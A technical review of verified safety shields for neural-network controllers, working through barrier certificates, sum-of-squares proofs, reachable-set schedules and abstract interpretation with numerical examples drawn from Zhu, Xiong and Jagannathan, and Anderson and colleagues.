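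In a simulated lane-keeping test, the filter kept a vehicle's projected sideways position to 3.43 m, within the 3.5 m limit. Without the filter, it reached 13.73 m. Kamaldar nevertheless states that the simulations do not verify invariance, that the paper does not analyse the time between samples, and that the trained networks are not proven to be control barrier functions. The compiler computes the constraint accurately, but the constraint does not guarantee safety if B is invalid. In one pendulum run with sensor noise and a delay of one step, the state left the region where the network's B was at most zero, although the filter found a permitted action at every step.

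## Zhu and colleagues, 2019: a verified simple program protects a neural network

Invariance is much easier to prove for a controller that is a simple formula than for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the network unchanged, train a short program of linear controllers to imitate it, and prove that the program would keep the system safe if it ran by itself. The proof produces a barrier function, which the shield uses as its monitor, with the program as its backup controller.

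Zhu and colleagues found that the best network verifiers of the time could not verify a neural controller over unlimited time when the system's dynamics were complex. They justified using a simple linear program as a substitute by citing an earlier observation that a linear controller can make a robot stand up but cannot learn to make it walk efficiently. If staying safe is more like standing than walking, a linear program is good enough for the safety proof, and the network can be used for performance.

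### Training a program to imitate the network

In the introductory example, a network balances an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. Both start within 20 degrees (or degrees per second) of zero and must stay within 90. The program that will imitate the network has the form

a = θ₁η + θ₂ω,

so the search has only two numbers to find.

The search starts with both numbers at zero and lets the program, rather than the network, control a simulated pendulum. In each state, it compares the program's action with the one the network would have chosen. The score for that state is minus the squared difference, or a large fixed penalty if the state is unsafe. Letting the program control the pendulum matters because an imperfect copy soon reaches states that the network would have avoided, and the network's actions are most useful for correcting it there.

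To improve the program, the algorithm picks a random direction δ in the space of coefficients and runs two altered versions, one with θ + νδ and one with θ − νδ, where ν is a small number. If their total scores are D₊ and D₋, the update is

θ ← θ + r(D₊ − D₋)δ/ν,

where r is a learning rate. The coefficients move towards whichever version did better, by an amount that depends on how much better it did. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, so the network's size and architecture make no difference to it.

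For the pendulum, the search found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω. If the pendulum leans 0.1 radians to the right and is falling further at 0.1 radians per second, the action is about −1.8, a push back to the left. The penalty steers the search away from programs that let the pendulum fall in simulation, but the resulting program still has to be proved safe.

### Sum-of-squares programming

Once the program's coefficients are fixed, the next state is a known function F(s) of the current state s, and B is the only unknown in the certificate's conditions. Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial B whose value never rises from one state to the next, so each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative over a region with infinitely many states.

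Deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial is ever negative is computationally hard. Sum-of-squares programming tests a stricter property that is much easier to check. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere, because no square is. For example,

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 1)² + x².

To find such a decomposition, a computer lists the monomials 1, x and x² in a vector z and writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Several choices of Q give the same polynomial, because x² is both x times x and 1 times x². Here, Q can be any matrix with rows (1, 0, −q), (0, 2q − 1, 0) and (−q, 0, 1). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when at least one of these matrices is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is at least zero for every vector v. This holds for every q from ½ to 1. Setting q = 1 gives the decomposition above, and q = ½ gives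 (x² − ½)² + ¾.

The suitable values of q form an unbroken interval because any weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The set of solutions is therefore convex, and a solver can improve a trial solution step by step without getting stuck at one that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. These problems are called semidefinite programs.

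The conditions on B apply only in certain regions, so the method needs a way to switch them off elsewhere. Suppose the unsafe states are those where a known polynomial u(s) is at least zero. The solver looks for a B and a second polynomial σ, itself a sum of squares, for which

B − σu − ε

is a sum of squares, where ε is a small positive constant. In an unsafe state σu is at least zero, so B is at least ε. In the other states σu can be negative, which leaves B free to be negative too. The initial states enter in the same way with the sign of B reversed.

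A system with one variable shows all three conditions at work. Let x halve at every step, let the initial states be those with |x| ≤ 1, and let the unsafe states be those with |x| ≥ 2. The function B = x² − 2 is a valid certificate:

| Condition | Expression that must be a sum of squares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | −B − σ(1 − x²), with σ = 1 | 1 |
| Separation | B − σ(x² − 4) − ε, with σ = 1 and ε = 1 | 1 |
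| No increase | B(x) − B(x/2) | ¾x² |

In a real problem the coefficients of B and of every σ are unknown, but these expressions are linear in them, so the search for all of them together is still convex. It would not be convex if the controller's coefficients were also unknown, because B(F(s)) would multiply them by the coefficients of B. This is a good reason to find the program first and the certificate afterwards.

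The search can fail even when the program is safe, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares and a valid B may need a higher degree than the designer allowed. The dynamics also have to be polynomial, so Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as the sine with their Taylor expansions, and the proof then applies to these approximate equations. A cubic expansion of the sine is almost exact at 20 degrees, but at 90 degrees it gives 0.925 instead of 1.

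### Why the numerical answer needs an exact check

Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers and stop when the equations hold to within a small tolerance. The resulting errors are harmless if the polynomial stays well above zero, but many certificates contain expressions that equal zero at some point. For example, (x − 1)² is zero at x = 1 and becomes negative there if rounding lowers its constant term by a billionth. The no-increase condition has such a point at every state where the system can rest, because B(s) − B(F(s)) is zero when F(s) = s.

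One remedy is to convert the solver's output to fractions and confirm in exact arithmetic that the identity holds and the matrix is positive semidefinite. Another is to ask the solver for a solution with some margin, then prove that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. Zhu and colleagues find their polynomials with Mosek, a commercial numerical solver, and use Z3, a solver for logical formulas, to check that the resulting regions cover every initial state. They describe no exact check of Mosek's polynomials, so their verification depends on Mosek's tolerance.

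*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary for this kind of safety proof to carry over to a neural network running in finite precision.

### One branch at a time

A single linear controller may not be provably safe from every initial state, so Zhu and colleagues build the program branch by branch, using counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

The loop first picks an initial state that no proved region covers yet. It draws a box around that state, at first large enough to contain all the initial states. It then trains a linear controller for starting states in the box and searches for a barrier function. If the search fails, the loop halves the size of the box and trains again. A smaller box makes the task easier because the controller has fewer situations to handle and the region B ≤ 0 has fewer states to include.

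If the search succeeds, the controller becomes a new branch of the program, with B ≤ 0 as the condition for using it. The loop then looks for another uncovered initial state and stops when there is none. The region B ≤ 0 can extend far beyond the box that produced it, so a few branches may be enough.

### The Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop on a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and a controlled force a, its equations are

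dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The position starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and the velocity between −2 and 2. Neither may ever exceed 5 in magnitude.

The loop first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36), near the middle. After shrinking the box, it found the controller a = 0.39x − 1.41y and the barrier function

B₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

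The region B₁ ≤ 0 covers much of the initial box but misses a part on the right. At (2.249, 2), where the weight is far to the right and still moving outwards, B₁ is about +1,129. The loop took this state as its next starting point and found a second controller, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with

B₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

At (2.249, 2), B₂ is about −164, so the second controller acts. Its force is 0.88 × 2.249 − 2.34 × 2 ≈ −2.70. With the spring and friction included, dy/dt is about −17.5. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the state is (2.269, 1.825) and B₂ has fallen to about −181. The weight has moved slightly further out, but it has slowed enough to be deeper inside the safe region.

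The two regions together cover all the initial states, so the loop stops. The finished program uses the first controller if B₁ ≤ 0. Otherwise, it uses the second if B₂ ≤ 0.

The order of the tests allows a short proof that the program switching between the two controllers is safe, which does not follow automatically from their separate certificates. Take any state in the union of the two regions. If B₁ ≤ 0, the first controller acts, and its certificate guarantees that B₁ ≤ 0 in the next state. If B₁ > 0, then B₂ ≤ 0, so the second controller acts, and its certificate guarantees that B₂ ≤ 0 in the next state. In both cases the next state is in the union, so the union is invariant. It contains every initial state and no unsafe state.

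The order also prevents endless switching, because once the system enters the first region, the first controller keeps it there. In a simulation from (2.249, 2) with the same 0.01-second steps, the weight moves out to about 2.38 and turns back, and the system enters the first region after 39 steps, after which the second controller is no longer used.

Exact coefficients matter because rounding can change whether a region covers the initial box. At the box's corner (−2.5, −2), B₂ is positive, so the first region alone has to cover the corner, but B₁ computed from the printed coefficients is only about −1.2. The coefficient of x⁴ is rounded to one decimal place, and since x⁴ is about 39 at the corner, a rounding error of 0.05 would change B₁ by almost 2. A reader therefore cannot confirm from the published digits that the region defined by the true polynomial includes the corner.

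### The shield at work

When the program has several branches, the shield accepts the network's action if any branch's barrier function is at most zero in the predicted next state. Otherwise, the shield uses the action from the program branch that applies to the current state.

This gives the network more freedom than the program has. The network may move back and forth between the two regions, whereas the program by itself never leaves the first region once inside. The network's actions may also differ greatly from the program's. At (2.249, 2), the program outputs −2.7, but the shield would block an outward push only if it exceeded about 96, because one step of 0.01 seconds is too short for most actions to use up the margin.

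Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems, among them a satellite, a quadcopter, the cooling of server racks and a model of blood-sugar control. They ran each network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Seven of the networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. The other eight gave these results:

| System | State variables | Branches in the program | Failures without the shield | Interventions with it |
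|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 |
| Cart-pole (a pole balanced on a cart) | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 |

For the pendulum, the shield prevented 60 failures with 65 interventions in five million steps, just over one per failure. For the last system, a switched oscillator whose signal passes through a sixteenth-order filter, the shield replaced nearly 1.9 per cent of all actions, or about 250 for every failure of the unshielded network. The number can rise because the proved region is much smaller than the largest possible one, or because the network keeps steering the system back toward the boundary after each correction. The counts alone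 do not distinguish between these causes.

The shield also takes time to compute. It slowed the 18-variable oscillator by 21.31 per cent and the other systems by less than 10 per cent. Most of the slowdown comes from the monitor, which predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial at every step, whether or not it overrides the network's action. Interventions account for little of it, because the program's linear formula takes far less computation than the network it replaces.

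If the programs are safe by themselves, the reason to keep the network in these tests is speed. The shielded network brought the cart-pole to a steady state in about 681 steps on average, while the program needed about 1,913. For the pendulum, the figures were 44 and 59. Where the gap is that small, running the program alone would be reasonable.

### Choosing the degree of the polynomial

The designer has to fix the degree of B before the search begins. A higher degree allows the boundary of the region to bend more, so the region can be larger and the shield less intrusive. Zhu and colleagues tried three degrees on three of the systems:

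| System | Degree | Time to verify | Interventions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | none found | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
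| Platoon of 8 cars | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 8 | none found | – | – |

These intervention counts are not comparable with those in the main results. The pendulum's shield intervened 65 times there and more than 30,000 times here. A change of degree could not explain that gap, so the experimental conditions must have differed. Different degrees can still be compared for the same system. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut the pendulum's interventions by about a quarter with little additional slowdown. For the self-driving car, it cut interventions by 4 per cent and nearly quadrupled the slowdown.

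The failures at the two ends have different causes. A polynomial of degree 2 describes an ellipse or a similarly simple shape, and no such shape worked for the pendulum or the car. For the platoon, the problem was too large. A general polynomial in 16 variables has 153 coefficients at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8. This growth is the main obstacle to sum-of-squares proofs for large machines, and later shields for systems with hundreds of variables had to get around it.

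### A new shield for a changed environment

A network trained for one machine may have to control a slightly different one or work under stricter limits. Retraining takes time, and an engineer often has to adjust the training settings by hand before it succeeds. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the old network and building only a new program and certificate for the new conditions.

They tried this with four changes. Building the new shield took from 239 seconds, for a cart-pole with a pole 0.15 m longer, to 581 seconds, for a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier. A single linear controller was enough in each case.

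The time saved is less impressive if one counts only computation. In the main tests, the pendulum's network took 962 seconds to train and its three-branch shield took 1,107 seconds to build. The stronger argument for a new shield is that it comes with a proof, which retraining would not provide.

The old network still behaves as it was trained to, however. When the researchers put an obstacle in front of the self-driving car, the network failed 203 times without a shield, and the new shield had to intervene 108,320 times. The network had never learned about the obstacle, so it kept proposing actions that the shield had to reject. For a change of that size, an engineer might use the shield as protection while retraining the network, rather than as a permanent substitute for retraining.

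The method also assumes that someone has noticed the change and can write down the new equations. If a pendulum gains weight during operation, it keeps running under a certificate for the lighter pendulum until the new shield is ready.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof covers a model that moves in Euler steps. This approximation has little effect in the Duffing example. B₂ falls by about 17 over the 0.01-second step from (2.249, 2), and the exact motion under a constant force gives a value about 0.6 lower than Euler's method does. But the certificate doesn't bound this error, which could matter near a boundary or with longer steps.

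The shield as printed is vulnerable to disturbances because it tests B only at a single predicted state, whereas Anderson and colleagues' shield checks every state that could follow. Even a certificate that is valid for every disturbance may not help, because it only covers what happens when the program acts. If a disturbance carries the system out of all the regions, no branch of the program applies and no action is proven safe.

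The loop that builds the program may also never finish. Some initial states may be unsafe under any controller, or safe only under a nonlinear one. Others may need a polynomial of higher degree than the designer chose. In all these cases the loop keeps halving the box around the state and never succeeds. The method is still sound, because a program that covers only some of the initial states is still safe when started from those. But the engineer cannot tell from the loop's failure to finish whether to change the polynomial, the form of the controller or the machine.

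### Zhu's later work

The benchmark figures date from 2019 and describe small systems and the solvers of that time. Zhu's later work still replaces a network with something easier to verify, but changes when the verification takes place. In *He Zhu's Research Statement*, Zhu chooses to put the verifier inside the training loop rather than check a model after training.

*Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) presents VEL, a tool that trains a program of if-then-else rules with linear branches and runs it without a neural network. For each time step, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy, including states between measurements. These sets also include some states the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates from step to step, so a good controller can fail the check. VEL therefore measures how far the worst state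 in the sets violates the specification and adjusts the program to reduce that violation to zero. The adjustment uses pairs of random perturbations, much like the 2019 imitation search, but the verifier now provides the score.

VEL produced verified programs for all 14 benchmarks. Seven passed at the first attempt, and the others needed 2 to 196 seconds of further training. VEL can still get stuck with some violation remaining. Wang and Zhu conclude that the approach removes the need for a shield, which is true when a short program performs well enough to control the system alone. They cite evidence that learned programs can match or beat networks, but the 2019 cart-pole program was nearly three times slower than its network. Most of VEL's proofs cover a fixed number of steps, and only three benchmarks have a proof for unlimited time.

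*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) again uses a shield, this time for systems whose equations are unknown. Its method, VELM, fits a formula built from arithmetic, sines and cosines to recorded transitions and adds an error margin wide enough to cover all of them. It then distils the network into a series of linear controllers, one for each time step, and computes the sets of states that these controllers can reach. The shield lets the network act only if every possible next state lies inside one of those sets. Wang and Zhu chose not to use barrier certificates because the methods for finding them work poorly on non-polynomial dynamics.

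This guarantee is weaker than the 2019 one because it lasts only for the length of the task and depends on the learned formula. If the true next state falls outside the error margin with probability at most δ at each step, the system is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, that is about 82 per cent. The first round of data collection also runs without protection, since there is no model yet. In the tests, networks trained under VELM took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than networks trained under SPICE, an earlier shield that also learns its model. VELM's shield intervened at rates from 1 to 49 per cent, depending on the system.

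Wang and Zhu's *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* restores proofs that hold for unlimited time, provided that the equations are known and the disturbances are bounded. Their method, VEL-∞, divides a repetitive task into stages, such as driving a car from one side of a valley to the other and then back. For each stage, it distils a network into linear controllers and proves that they take every state in the stage's starting set into the next stage's starting set. If the last stage ends inside the set where the cycle began, the cycle can repeat forever. The proof doesn't need a polynomial that holds for the whole motion, because the system only has to return to a known set once per cycle.

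Other researchers still use polynomials but find them differently. *Learning Aided Safe Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees* (2025) uses learning to propose a candidate made up of several barrier functions, so the verifier only has to check it. This takes less computation than using a solver to generate a verified certificate directly, and it avoids simplifying the conditions in ways that exclude some valid certificates. *An iterative scheme of hybrid controller synthesis for nonlinear systems* (2025) uses barrier certificates to synthesise neural controllers that are themselves proved safe. The verifiers that Zhu and colleagues tried in 2019 could not produce such proofs.

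## Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021: shields for systems with hundreds of variables

The largest example in Zhu and colleagues' paper had 18 state variables, though they presented their method as a promising way to verify machine learning in high-dimensional control systems. Two of the paper's four authors, Xiong and Jagannathan, later criticized the method in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They objected that a simple program that imitates a network can be impossible to verify if the network has goals other than safety, and they found that the search for a polynomial barrier function takes too long when there are many variables.

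Xiong and Jagannathan tested the first objection on a pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal. They rewarded some networks only for safety and others also for keeping the pendulum moving faster than 0.1 radians per second. For each kind of reward, they distilled 50 linear controllers and checked them with the 2019 tool. The tool verified 35 of the 50 when the reward covered only safety, and none when it also covered speed.

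The tool verified 35 safe linear controllers for this pendulum. Any of them could also serve as a backup for the restless network, because a backup's proof doesn't depend on the network it protects. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore design the backup for safety alone instead of making it imitate the network.

### A family of linear controllers

Their starting point is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design for systems with linear equations. For a pendulum with angle η, angular velocity ω and torque a, it is the linear formula for a that minimises the sum over time of

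q₁η² + q₂ω² + ra².

Large values of q₁ and q₂ make the controller correct errors forcefully, while a large r makes it use less torque. Once the designer chooses these weights, standard software computes the controller directly.

Xiong and Jagannathan draw the weights at random, with each q between 0 and 20 and r between 0 and 10, because nobody knows in advance which weights will give a controller that can be proved safe. Each draw gives a different controller, such as a = −22.1η − 10.4ω for the pendulum. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) also starts its shield from an LQR controller, but improves it using counterexamples.

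### Reachable sets instead of a polynomial

With linear dynamics and a linear controller, each time step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds some noise. The state after 100 steps is therefore another matrix times the initial state, plus the accumulated noise. Take a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m, with gravity rounded to 10 m/s², steps of 0.01 seconds and the controller above. Without noise,

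η₁₀₀ = 0.306η₀ + 0.034ω₀

ω₁₀₀ = −0.408η₀ − 0.045ω₀.

In the paper's example, η₀ and ω₀ are both between −0.314 and 0.314. To find the largest possible value of a variable, the verifier uses the upper limit wherever the coefficient is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative. After 100 steps, the angle is within 0.107 of zero and the angular velocity within 0.142. If noise can also shift each variable by up to 0.0015 at every step, the limits become 0.21 and 0.27. The verifier computes each step's box from the initial box rather than the previous step's, so the overestimate from using boxes does not build up.

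This is why the method works for systems with many variables. For a system with 896 variables, the matrix has about 800,000 entries, whereas a general polynomial of degree 4 has about 27 billion coefficients.

The noise formula, as printed, multiplies a single noise vector by a single matrix, which is exact only if the disturbance is the same at every step, like a steady wind. A changing disturbance can push the system further. For example, if each step multiplies a variable by −0.5, a constant noise of 1 adds up to 0.5 after two steps, but a noise of −1 followed by 1 adds up to 1.5. A sound bound must add up the largest effect that noise can have at each step, as the limits of 0.21 and 0.27 do. The noise levels that Xiong and Jagannathan report as verified may therefore be too high for disturbances that vary quickly.

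### Searching for a schedule

One controller may not keep the system safe for the whole run, so the method builds a schedule that picks a controller from the family every k steps. The choice depends only on the time, unlike in the 2019 program, which chose its branch by the system's current state. In most experiments, a run lasted 1,000 steps, k was 100 and the family had ten controllers, which gives ten billion possible schedules.

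The search extends schedules one stage at a time and drops any whose reachable set overlaps the unsafe states. In the paper's pendulum illustration, this eliminates two of the three controllers for the first 100 steps. The search also drops a schedule whose reachable set contains another schedule's at the same step. This loses nothing, because any continuation that is safe from the larger set is also safe from the smaller one.

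When a set overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier computes a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe at that step, and uses it to narrow the search further. To get this bound, it multiplies the volume that may lie in the unsafe region by the highest possible probability density. For example, if 0.5 units of a variable's range lie beyond the limit and the density is at most 0.3, the system is unsafe with a probability of at most 15 per cent, so it is safe with a probability of at least 85 per cent. A schedule is fully verified only if the lower bound is 100 per cent at every step. If none of 1,000 schedules meets this condition, the algorithm draws a new family of controllers.

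Randomly chosen schedules rarely passed. Xiong and Jagannathan drew 1,000 for each of five large systems, and a group of car platoons was the only system where any schedule reached a bound of 100 per cent. The bound averaged 37 per cent for the pendulums.

Reachable sets can also give a proof for unlimited time. In the example with noise of 0.0015, every state after 100 steps is back inside the initial box, so the same controller can restart and repeat the cycle forever. The states the system passes through during one cycle then form an invariant set, although no one has written down a polynomial for it. More generally, if the dynamics do not change over time and a later reachable set lies inside an earlier one, the controllers used between those two steps can repeat indefinitely.

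### How close the network must stay to the backup

At each step, the shield computes the next state under the network's action and under the scheduled controller's action. It accepts the network's action if every state that action could lead to under the real noise is one the scheduled controller could also have reached under the larger noise assumed in the proof. The network's deviation then has the same effect as a disturbance that the proof covers. The shield also accepts the action if every possible next state is in the initial set. If neither condition holds, the shield intervenes.

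For the pendulum, the proof allowed for noise of up to 0.015, and the real noise was at most 0.0015. The two predicted states may therefore differ by at most 0.0135 in each variable. Over a 0.01-second step, this means the network's torque may differ from the backup's by at most 1.35 newton-metres. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0, the backup's torque is −11.05, so the shield accepts only torques between −12.4 and −9.7.

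The network has far more freedom inside the initial set. At η = 0.1 and ω = 0, the shield accepts almost any torque up to 30 newton-metres in either direction. The reward for keeping the pendulum moving required a speed of only 0.1, so the network could earn it without leaving the box. The 2019 shield has no fixed limit on how far the network's action may differ from the backup's, inside or outside the initial set.

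To give the network more freedom, a designer can assume more noise in the proof, but this enlarges the reachable sets. With noise of 0.015 in the worked example, the limits after 100 steps are about 1.14 for the angle and 1.37 for the angular velocity. These are still safe, but the set no longer fits inside the initial box, so the proof for unlimited time fails.

For the initial-set exception, the proof covers only a system that begins in that set and follows the schedule from its first controller, so the shield has to restart the schedule whenever it relies on the exception. In the paper's illustration, the schedule uses the second controller from step 100 onwards, but that controller is unsafe if it runs for 100 steps from the initial set. The published soundness proof does not address the need to restart.

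### The comparison with the 2019 tool

Xiong and Jagannathan ran both methods on 20 benchmarks with a limit of one hour. The 2019 tool found no verified controller on 13 of them, and the new method solved all 20. It then went on to larger groups of simulated helicopters:

| Helicopters | State variables | Average time to find a verified schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2.1 s |
| 4 | 112 | 8.3 s |
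| 8 | 224 | 70 s |
| 16 | 448 | 458 s |
| 32 | 896 | 2,963 s |
| 64 | 1,792 | none within the limit |

The time for 32 helicopters had a standard deviation of 2,907 seconds over ten runs. Given the average, some runs must have taken well over an hour, so the limit can't have applied to the whole search.

The larger benchmarks are less demanding than their size suggests. Each combines copies of one small system, with a different random offset for each copy. The benchmark appendix gives the combined equations as a block-diagonal matrix, so no copy affects any other. An engineer could verify 32 helicopters one at a time, which at 2.1 seconds each would take just over a minute instead of 49 minutes. The benchmarks show that the method can handle large matrices, but they don't test it on hundreds of variables that influence one another.

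In the comparison with the 2019 tool, 15 of the 20 benchmarks were also stacks of two, four or eight copies of a smaller system, so at least eight of that tool's 13 failures were on problems that could have been split up. All 20 benchmarks had linear dynamics, which the new method requires, while the 2019 tool was built for polynomial dynamics in general.

### Training under the shield

Xiong and Jagannathan also kept the shield running while the network learned. They left the shield unchanged, whereas the year before, Anderson and colleagues had updated theirs during training. No shielded network violated its specification on any benchmark. Without a shield, training a network to fly a drone in changing wind produced 864,467 violations.

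The rewards in this table count only performance goals such as staying in motion:

| System | State variables | Violations in training without the shield | Shielded network's reward, relative to the unshielded network | Relative to the linear controllers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,437 | 2.65 | 8.59 |
| Drone in wind | 6 | 864,467 | 3.35 | 4.54 |
| Platoon of cars | 15 | 69 | 1.83 | 30.58 |
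| 8 helicopters | 224 | 1,388 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 2 cart-poles | 8 | 1,775 | 0.64 | 2.59 |
| 4 cart-poles | 16 | 3,529 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
| 2 platoons | 30 | 1,137 | 0.76 | 11.84 |
| 4 platoons | 60 | 1,863 | 0.60 | 15.94 |

The shielded network earned more than the unshielded one on 19 of 24 benchmarks. The last four rows are the main results where it earned less, and an appendix adds a fifth, a group of eight platoons, at 0.75. One reason for the gains is that the unshielded network's training reward covered both safety and performance, while the shielded network could be trained for performance alone.

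The losses may be partly because the shield checks all the copies in a stack together, so one badly placed cart-pole causes it to replace the actions for every cart-pole. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stacked pendulums and drones still did better with the shield.

Xiong and Jagannathan left the groups of 16 and 32 helicopters out of this experiment because reinforcement learning could not find a reasonable controller for them within an hour. For the system with 896 variables, they therefore had a verified backup but no learned controller for it to protect. The largest system they ran with a shielded network had 224 variables.

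### The price of scaling

The method is fast because it gives up much of what the 2019 system could express. The safe region must be a box, with fixed upper and lower limits for each variable, so it cannot represent a room with an obstacle in the middle.

The dynamics must also be linear, although they may change over time, as the drone's do. For the pendulum, Xiong and Jagannathan replace sin η with η and note that a large enough noise term covers the error. For the 1-metre pendulum, the error in one step reaches 0.015, the entire noise allowance, at about 56 degrees, but the specification permits angles of up to 90 degrees. The proof therefore applies to the real pendulum only if the reachable set stays well below 90 degrees.

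The theorem about the shield covers a fixed number of steps, which for the pendulum was 500, or five seconds of operation. Extending the guarantee to longer runs requires showing that a later reachable set lies inside an earlier one.

### Scale since 2021

By 2021, existing methods could already check far larger linear systems if the controller was given. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2018) reached a billion variables for a system with enough structure to exploit. Xiong and Jagannathan's problem was harder because they also had to find the controllers.

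Large networks whose parts do interact, such as power grids, need a different approach. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), constructing one certificate for the whole network is intractable, but building certificates for the parts and combining them is a promising alternative.

Another way is to use monotone dynamics, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) used this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. If high values are also the dangerous ones, as with congestion, the verifier can check a limited number of extreme cases instead of sampling the whole state space.

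Provably safe learned controllers for robots still involve far fewer variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on tasks with up to 10 state variables, a size at which earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical.

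## Anderson and colleagues, 2020: shields proved again during training

A network does most of its dangerous exploration during training. Zhu and colleagues built their shields after training, which is early enough if the network learns in a simulator but too late if it learns on a real robot. The robot needs a shield from the first step of training, before anyone knows how the trained network will behave.

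A fixed shield also limits what the network can learn. Suppose the only backup controller an engineer has proved safe for a car brakes at 2 m/s². At 13.8 m/s, that controller needs 48 m to stop, so the shield keeps the car at least 48 m from a wall at that speed, although full braking would stop it in 19 m. The network therefore never trains on later braking, however long training lasts.

Anderson and colleagues' system, REVEL (reinforcement learning with verified exploration), improves the backup controller at intervals during training and proves only the backup safe. An engineer could do without a backup by proving the network itself safe after every update, but training can involve many thousands of updates, and Anderson and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to verify a neural network that often. Anderson's later doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine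 Learning* (2023), explains the system in more detail.

### The combined controller

REVEL models the dynamics as a function P that maps a state and an action to a set containing every possible next state. It ignores probabilities, so a gust of wind that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as an ordinary breeze. The backup controller b has an invariant set φ that contains every initial state and no unsafe state.

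If N is the network, the combined controller follows this rule:

if P(s, N(s)) ⊆ φ, use N(s); otherwise, use b(s).

As with the braking car's shield, both branches keep the system in φ, whatever action the network outputs. A gradient update changes neither P nor φ, so a bad update may make the network perform worse and the shield intervene more often, but the system still stays in φ.

The test covers disturbances by requiring the whole set of possible next states to lie inside φ. Suppose the car's real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 4 m/s², so the invariant set consists of the states where B = v²/8 − d is at most zero. At d = 25 m and v = 13.8 m/s, the margin is about 1.2 m.

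The network now proposes to brake at 1 m/s². If the car brakes at exactly that rate, B is −0.16 after a tenth of a second, and a shield that checks only this predicted state accepts the action. But the real acceleration could be anything from −2 to 0 m/s², which puts B between −0.51 and +0.19. REVEL's test rejects the action because some possible next states lie outside the set.

### Abstract interpretation

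REVEL finds its invariant sets through abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by running a calculation on whole sets of values at once. Each set, called an abstract state, has a simple shape that a computer can store and update easily. The simplest is an interval.

As an example, let x be a vehicle's sideways distance in metres from the middle of its lane. At each step the controller steers back by a fraction k of that distance, and wind moves the vehicle by up to 0.2 m either way:

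x′ = x − kx + w.

The vehicle starts between −1 and 1 and must never go beyond 1.5 on either side. With k = 0.5, the equation simplifies to x′ = 0.5x + w. Replacing x with the interval [−1, 1] and w with [−0.2, 0.2] gives

[−0.5, 0.5] + [−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.7, 0.7].

Every possible next state is inside [−1, 1], so [−1, 1] is an invariant set. This one calculation proves that the vehicle stays safe forever from any starting point in that interval, under every wind the model allows.

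The answer can be too pessimistic. If the computer works with the original equation and treats x and −kx as separate quantities, it adds [−1, 1], [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.2, 0.2] and gets [−1.7, 1.7]. To reach 1.7, the vehicle would have to be at +1 but steer as if it were at −1, so the analysis warns of a violation that can't happen. Abstract interpretation can include states that the system never reaches, which means a warning may be a false alarm. But a proof of safety is reliable, because the analysis includes every state the system does reach.

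With several state variables, the interval becomes a box with limits for each variable. REVEL propagates such sets forward from the initial states and collects them into φ. φ must meet the same three conditions as the region B ≤ 0 in a barrier certificate, although REVEL does not search for a polynomial B or use sum-of-squares programming.

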